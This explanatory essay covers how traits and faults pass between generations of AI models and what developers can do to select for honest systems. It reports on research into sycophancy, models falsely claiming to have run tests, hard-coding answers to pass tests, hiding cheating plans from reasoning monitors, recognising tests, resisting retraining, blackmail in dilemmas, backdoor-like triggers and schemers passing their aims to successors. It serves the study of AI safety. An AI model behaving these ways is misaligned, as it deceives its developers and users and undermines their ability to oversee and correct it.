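*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits grow stronger as each generation of models teaches the next. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and "bliss", a mystical manner whose talk of spirals and dyads closely resembles the posts Lopez collected. They then trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. An AI judge scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted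 a rise of at least 15 points, in the fourth round or later, as amplification.

In the first two set-ups, models learned by imitating either chat answers or free-form documents. Each round normally started again from the original model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. The traits mostly stayed level or faded, though they grew stronger in 12 of the 270 trials with documents. With enough chat examples, traits could persist for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger.

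The few increases with chat answers did not recur reliably. The researchers repeated one case of growing superstitious optimism ten times, changing only the random choices made after the first model, and the growth never recurred. A case of growing sycophancy recurred in five of ten repeats. Strong amplification also tended to break the model. By the end of one series, the model answered with little except lucky emojis, which any tester would notice.

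The third set-up used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely without a separate reward model. In each round, the preferred answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original. When training continued from the newest model's weights, traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights, although one combination of settings still produced some growth, which stopped after the second round.

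Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newest model. They used no human ratings, so the result shows what a steady preference would do if people had one. The researchers think sycophancy is a natural candidate for such a preference. Their experiments also used small datasets, single-message conversations, two families of open-weight models and only 12 test questions per trait. The results are a good reason to doubt that snowballing is automatic, but they may not carry over to the training of a leading model.

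Roe and colleagues' results also don't contradict the owl experiment. They tested whether a trait got stronger down a single line of models, while Cloud and colleagues tested whether a model without a trait could acquire it. A trait that never gets stronger in any model can still become more common by passing to models whose ancestors lacked it.

### A worked example of transmission bias

Suppose that 10% of AI systems sometimes claim to have run tests that they never ran. Customers dislike this when they notice, so these systems leave 0.8 times as many successors as others. All their successors have the habit too. A fraction m of the other systems' successors also pick it up from AI builders, for example because a model with the habit wrote some of their training data. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real trait.

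Let p be the share of systems with the habit and s their relative fitness. After one round the share is

p′ = [ps + (1 − p)m] / [1 − p(1 − s)]

The share rises if m is greater than p(1 − s), which here is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. With m at 3%, the new share is (0.08 + 0.027)/0.98, or about 10.9%. Selection lowers the share by about 1.8 percentage points, and transmission raises it by about 2.8.

| Successors that acquire the habit (m) | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds | Level it approaches |
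|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 3% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 15% |

Selection removes more of the habit as it becomes common, so its share eventually levels off at m/(1 − s). Customers in the last row penalise the habit just as much as those in the first, but after ten rounds it is 12 times as common. If m reached 20%, the habit would eventually spread to every system.

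The example also shows that a small leak matters most when customers hardly notice the trait. If such a trait has a fitness of 0.99, it would approach 100% with an m of just 1%. A trait that customers punish severely needs a large m to persist at any noticeable level.

### Accident or design?

An AI can pass on its traits without wanting them to spread. A model that is fond of owls has no plan for its successors when it writes lists of numbers. But an AI with aims of its own might choose data, grades or code so that its successors share those aims.

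In the causal graph of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a coding assistant's motives gain influence only through reward. Building a successor gives them another route to influence, which human approval controls less directly. A schemer would have a reason to use this route, since a successor with the same goal could pursue that goal as well as the schemer could. It is less clear what an influence-seeker would do, because if it wants influence only for itself, a successor with the same motive would be a rival.

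Cloud et al. and Roe et al. both observed traits passing to new models through text, which is direct experimental evidence for accidental inheritance. Self-preference in AI judges can have a similar effect by giving an unplanned advantage to candidates that resemble the judge.

There is much less evidence for deliberate favouring. In some experiments Claude 3 Opus behaved strategically to protect its values from retraining, which shows that a model can act to preserve its aims. Mythos 5 tried to influence an AI reviewer, but it did so to complete its task. The agent that deleted the markers improved its own score and may not have known it was doing so. None of these systems tried to pass its aims on to a successor, so deliberate favouring remains a prediction, and it depends on models having lasting aims.

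Accidental inheritance should leave different signs from a builder favouring its own aims. Accidental inheritance should pass on harmless quirks as readily as important values. A builder that favoured its own aims would concentrate on whatever served them, and might stop when it expected someone to check. It could also keep m high for a trait that customers and testers were working hard to remove, which accidental inheritance would do only by chance.

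### AI auditors

An AI that can pass on faults can also look for them, and can keep looking for longer than people would. If a model fails disastrously on one task in 10,000, an AI tester that tries 50,000 tasks has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, provided that the tasks are realistic and the tester can recognise a failure.

OpenAI researchers found evidence for the second ability in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). They trained a model to criticise code that other models had written, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found errors in training examples that people had rated flawless. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone.

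AI has also played the auditing game in which three human teams found a model's hidden objective. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent tools for questioning such a model and examining its internal activity. The agent found the objective 13% of the time in a single investigation, and 42% of the time when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The human teams with similar access did better, but an agent can repeat the work on every new model.

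In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that honestly reduced invented test results came from a lineage that had first made them easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such systems could evolve better safeguards or greater transparency if the evaluation criteria included them.

Someone still has to write those criteria, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. An auditor also needs to make different mistakes from the system it audits, as the human reviewer of the 100 faulty programs did. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, so this may become harder to arrange.

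## How can developers make honest and useful systems the ones that are selected?

AI auditors can give people better information when they select AI systems. Developers can also change what they reward, train a model's character directly, examine its internal workings, or limit who may copy it and build its successors.

### Better-informed judges

Training on approval works best when raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers can therefore give them reference material, more time, tools for running code, or an AI critic that points out errors. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan for an "oversight assistant" trained on a large number of experiments on one particular model. An overseer might ask whether that model treats users differently once it has guessed who they are. The assistant would turn the question into a testable criterion,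 then produce data that meet it. Giving people good reason to trust the assistant may be the hardest part.

Informed judgement takes more effort than a click, and it has a limit, though nobody knows when we will reach it. *Returning to ARC* notes that even optimists expect monitoring to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out.

Some faults only show up later, so developers can also ask users to rate advice again after it has had time to work or fail. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking models lost much of their lead in engagement, so late ratings would have favoured them less than early ones did.

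Late judgements are hard to interpret because many other things affect how someone's life is going. If users' well-being differed by a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions of a chatbot, a company would need about 1,600 users of each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A large company can easily manage that. But it can't tell which of a person's 500 conversations helped or harmed them, so late judgements are better for choosing between finished models than for rewarding single answers. They also miss people who have stopped using the chatbot.

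### Tests kept out of training

A held-out test can show whether a fix removed a fault or only improved the score developers were optimising. Better tests helped more than new questions did in Eicher's simulations.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used held-out tests in this way. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in audits that ran over several messages. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that such audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested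 whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A held-out test becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to decide what to do next. Suppose a test has 200 scenarios and a model misbehaves in 5% of scenarios of this kind, so it fails ten on average. The developers retrain it 20 times with different settings, none of which affects its behaviour, and keep the version with the fewest failures. By luck alone, that version will fail only about 4.7 scenarios on average. Its misbehaviour rate appears to have fallen from 5% to 2.4%, but it would still be 5% on new scenarios.

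A longer test reduces this effect. With 2,000 scenarios, the best of the 20 versions would still appear to misbehave about 4.1% of the time. But even with a longer test, developers who study the failures will fix those particular failures, and the remaining faults will increasingly be ones the test can't detect. Published scenarios can also end up in the text that later models learn from. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Teaching Claude Why* by experimenting on models pretrained before their test scenario was public.

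Testers can keep their tests useful for longer by writing new scenarios, by telling developers only whether a model passed, or by saving one test for the final decision. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic added 70 scenarios to its auditing tool Petri and made the tool's tests more realistic. However, secrecy makes problems harder to fix, because developers need to see what went wrong.

Developers can't safely test how a model behaves when it has a real chance to seize power, so they have to predict its behaviour from safer cases. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous input" for a situation in which an AI could successfully go rogue.

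### Rewarding sound steps

Most reinforcement learning rewards the outcome, such as code that passes its tests. *Process-based supervision* rewards each step based on whether it looks sound to an overseer when the model takes it. A coding assistant that adds a special case to get past a faulty test would lose reward for that step, even though the final program passes. A strategy that works only by fooling the final grader earns no extra reward unless the overseer approves of its individual steps.

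Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in school mathematics. Rewarding correct final answers produced about as many correct answers and required less labelling. But to get correct reasoning as well, the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it, a difference they could not have found by checking only the answers.

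Judging every step takes a lot of work and may hold back a model that has found a good method its overseers don't understand. Its main failure is that a step can look sound without being sound, so the overseer's weaknesses matter as much as before, but now in judging each step. The written steps may also not be the ones that produced the answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

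### Permitting the shortcut

If developers can't remove a loophole from training, they can give the model permission to use it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes two ways to make the intended motives more likely to be selected: change the rewards to match the instructions, or change the instructions to match the rewards. *Inoculation prompting* does the second. Developers tell the model during training that it may use the loophole, then leave that instruction out after release. Because a model that used the loophole in training was following instructions, the reward did not strengthen a habit of disobeying.

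In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this in four settings by fine-tuning small models on flawed examples. In one setting, every example program passed the visible test case by hard-coding the expected answer. For some of the models, the researchers added a request for code that worked only on that test case. When later prompted without the request, these models cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than models trained without it. With two of the four wordings of the request, they even did better than before training.

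Requests that made the model misbehave even before training tended to protect best, presumably because training then had little left to change. Wichers and colleagues checked five cases, and in four of them the correlation between how much a request made the original model misbehave and how well it protected was between 0.57 and 0.90. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective. Developers also have to know about a fault before they can write a request for it. Early results suggested that the protection may fade with longer training, and two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

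Evidence on inoculation from reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models used a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts when their instructions pointed to it, and almost never after those words were removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculation suppressed cheating "only partially and inconsistently". Anthropic has nevertheless used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

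A model may also keep the fault but show it only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they gave the model the same instruction and asked about other things, about 22% of its answers showed broad misbehaviour of the kind that training on insecure code can cause. The figure was about 12% when the model had learned from answers it wrote itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the training instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and misbehaviour later returned under a harmless instruction, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Models like these can show no misbehaviour on standard tests, which don't include the trigger.

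*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair in which researchers restore the instruction and train the model to answer as it does when the instruction is absent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels feedback with the kind of evaluation that produced it. The hope is that a model will learn how weak and strong evaluations differ in what they reward, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour a stronger evaluation would reward. So far only two small experiments support this idea.

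### Satisfying cheap preferences

If training has already produced an unintended preference, such as a desire for high scores, satisfying that preference may be easier than removing it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider doing so for as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously. It compares such preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can drive people to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

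If a system seeks reward, developers could give it the maximum reward after every task and apply the resulting update to a copy of the weights that they never use. The system would gain little by cheating because it would get the reward anyway, though this doesn't change which motives training strengthens. Developers could then drop bonuses for good work and rely on the system's wish to help, so that quality no longer depends on what they can check.

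Developers would find the right payment by offering the system a choice on real tasks. It could choose between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. If it is indifferent between the two, the payment is about right. In theory, a system whose preferences are all inexpensive to satisfy would then try to seize control only if it thought its chance of success was greater than 0.99 times the probability that the developers will keep paying. If it is 90% confident that they will, it would need a chance of success above about 89%.

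Redwood Research expects that a satisfied system might put in less effort, though developers can test for this. A more serious risk is that other unintended motives will then guide the system's behavior. If a system mostly wants reward but also has a weaker desire for power, satisfying its desire for reward leaves power as its main unintended aim. The method also won't satisfy influence-seekers or schemers, because developers cannot easily give away influence over a deployed model.

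The evidence consists of two informal trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 was offered charitable donations and mostly denied having preferences. Those denials may be true, but the model's reasoning in one trial suggested that it saw such preferences as unwelcome. If a developer has retrained models for admitting to preferences, it has selected for models that deny them.

### Shaping character directly

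The remedies so far mostly adjust the rewards for particular behaviour. Developers can also try to teach a model good character, and hope that it behaves well in situations they didn't anticipate. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples.

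| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

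The advice examples resembled the test much less than the other examples did, yet training on them matched the best result with a small fraction of the text. The model trained on them also did best in separate audits, where training on close copies of the test had brought no improvement. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

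Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison. In a separate experiment, gains from the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on invented documents did not protect models from the broader misbehaviour that learning to cheat can cause.

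Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was more pessimistic in December 2026, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of example that carried over well and another that did not. But developers can't assume that their own examples will carry over well. By May, when Kutasov and colleagues wrote, Anthropic had used these methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. If Mythos 5 had the same training, that training did not prevent the attack on a real software project in July.

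Good examples in the training data can also hide the effect of bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversation. The model misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 22.3% when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the good examples had outweighed the bad.

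### Selecting on internal workings

Training and testing select models by their behaviour, so a faulty model may have been under strong pressure to behave well in front of a grader. As long as nobody has trained on readings of the model's internal activity, nothing has pushed that activity to hide the fault. This is the main reason to expect such readings to be harder to fake than good behaviour.

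Adjusting a model's internal activity can help developers test it, as the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers therefore adjusted its internal activity to suppress that recognition and examined how it behaved. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on dilemmas like those in one of the tests, and that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

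*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It uses two copies of the model. One describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods because training did not directly reward the descriptions for being true.

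These methods require access to the weights, but they may become more necessary as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Training a model against a reading could make the reading unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a reading looks suspicious, training reinforces any change that stops the penalty. The fault may go away, or it may take a form that the reading can't detect. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports this happening with written reasoning. When the researchers heavily penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

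Developers can reduce this risk by using the readings to choose between finished models and to trace the causes of faults, without using them as rewards in training. Choosing one of 16 candidates by a reading conveys at most four bits of information, equivalent to four yes-or-no answers. A training run that scored a million attempts could convey far more, giving the model many more opportunities to change in ways that the reading misses. Even without training on a reading, developers eventually make it less reliable by reusing it, as with any test.

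### Keeping control of copying

Developers can select for honest and useful systems only while they decide which systems continue. Szathmáry's team want central control over AI reproduction and, like Boudry, support a ban on self-copying agents. Both measures would keep that decision with people.

Within a company, a person could approve each new model and record which earlier models wrote its training data, proposed its design and graded it. The company could also give those jobs to unrelated models. Using a different base for the model that writes the data should block much of the hidden inheritance that Cloud and colleagues found. In the earlier example, some systems claim to have run tests they never ran, and 3% of the successors of systems without this habit pick it up. If using a different base cut that share to 0.5%, the habit would settle at 2.5% of systems instead of 15%, even if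 customers disliked it no more than before.

These rules would slow development, and a company may not have a second base model of equal quality. Approval could also become a formality if overstretched staff rely on summaries written by the systems they are supposed to control.

Open weights are the biggest obstacle, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or stop them from training away its safeguards. But publishing weights also lets outsiders examine a model's internal activity without the developer's permission, and many of the experiments on inoculation prompting depended on open-weight models.

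A rule that binds every company would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful alone, if governments can enforce it. Enforcement should be easier for training the largest models, which takes huge data centres, than for copying finished ones, which takes far less equipment. Governments would also have to decide which systems need approval, and could start with the thresholds that Rana and Singh propose.
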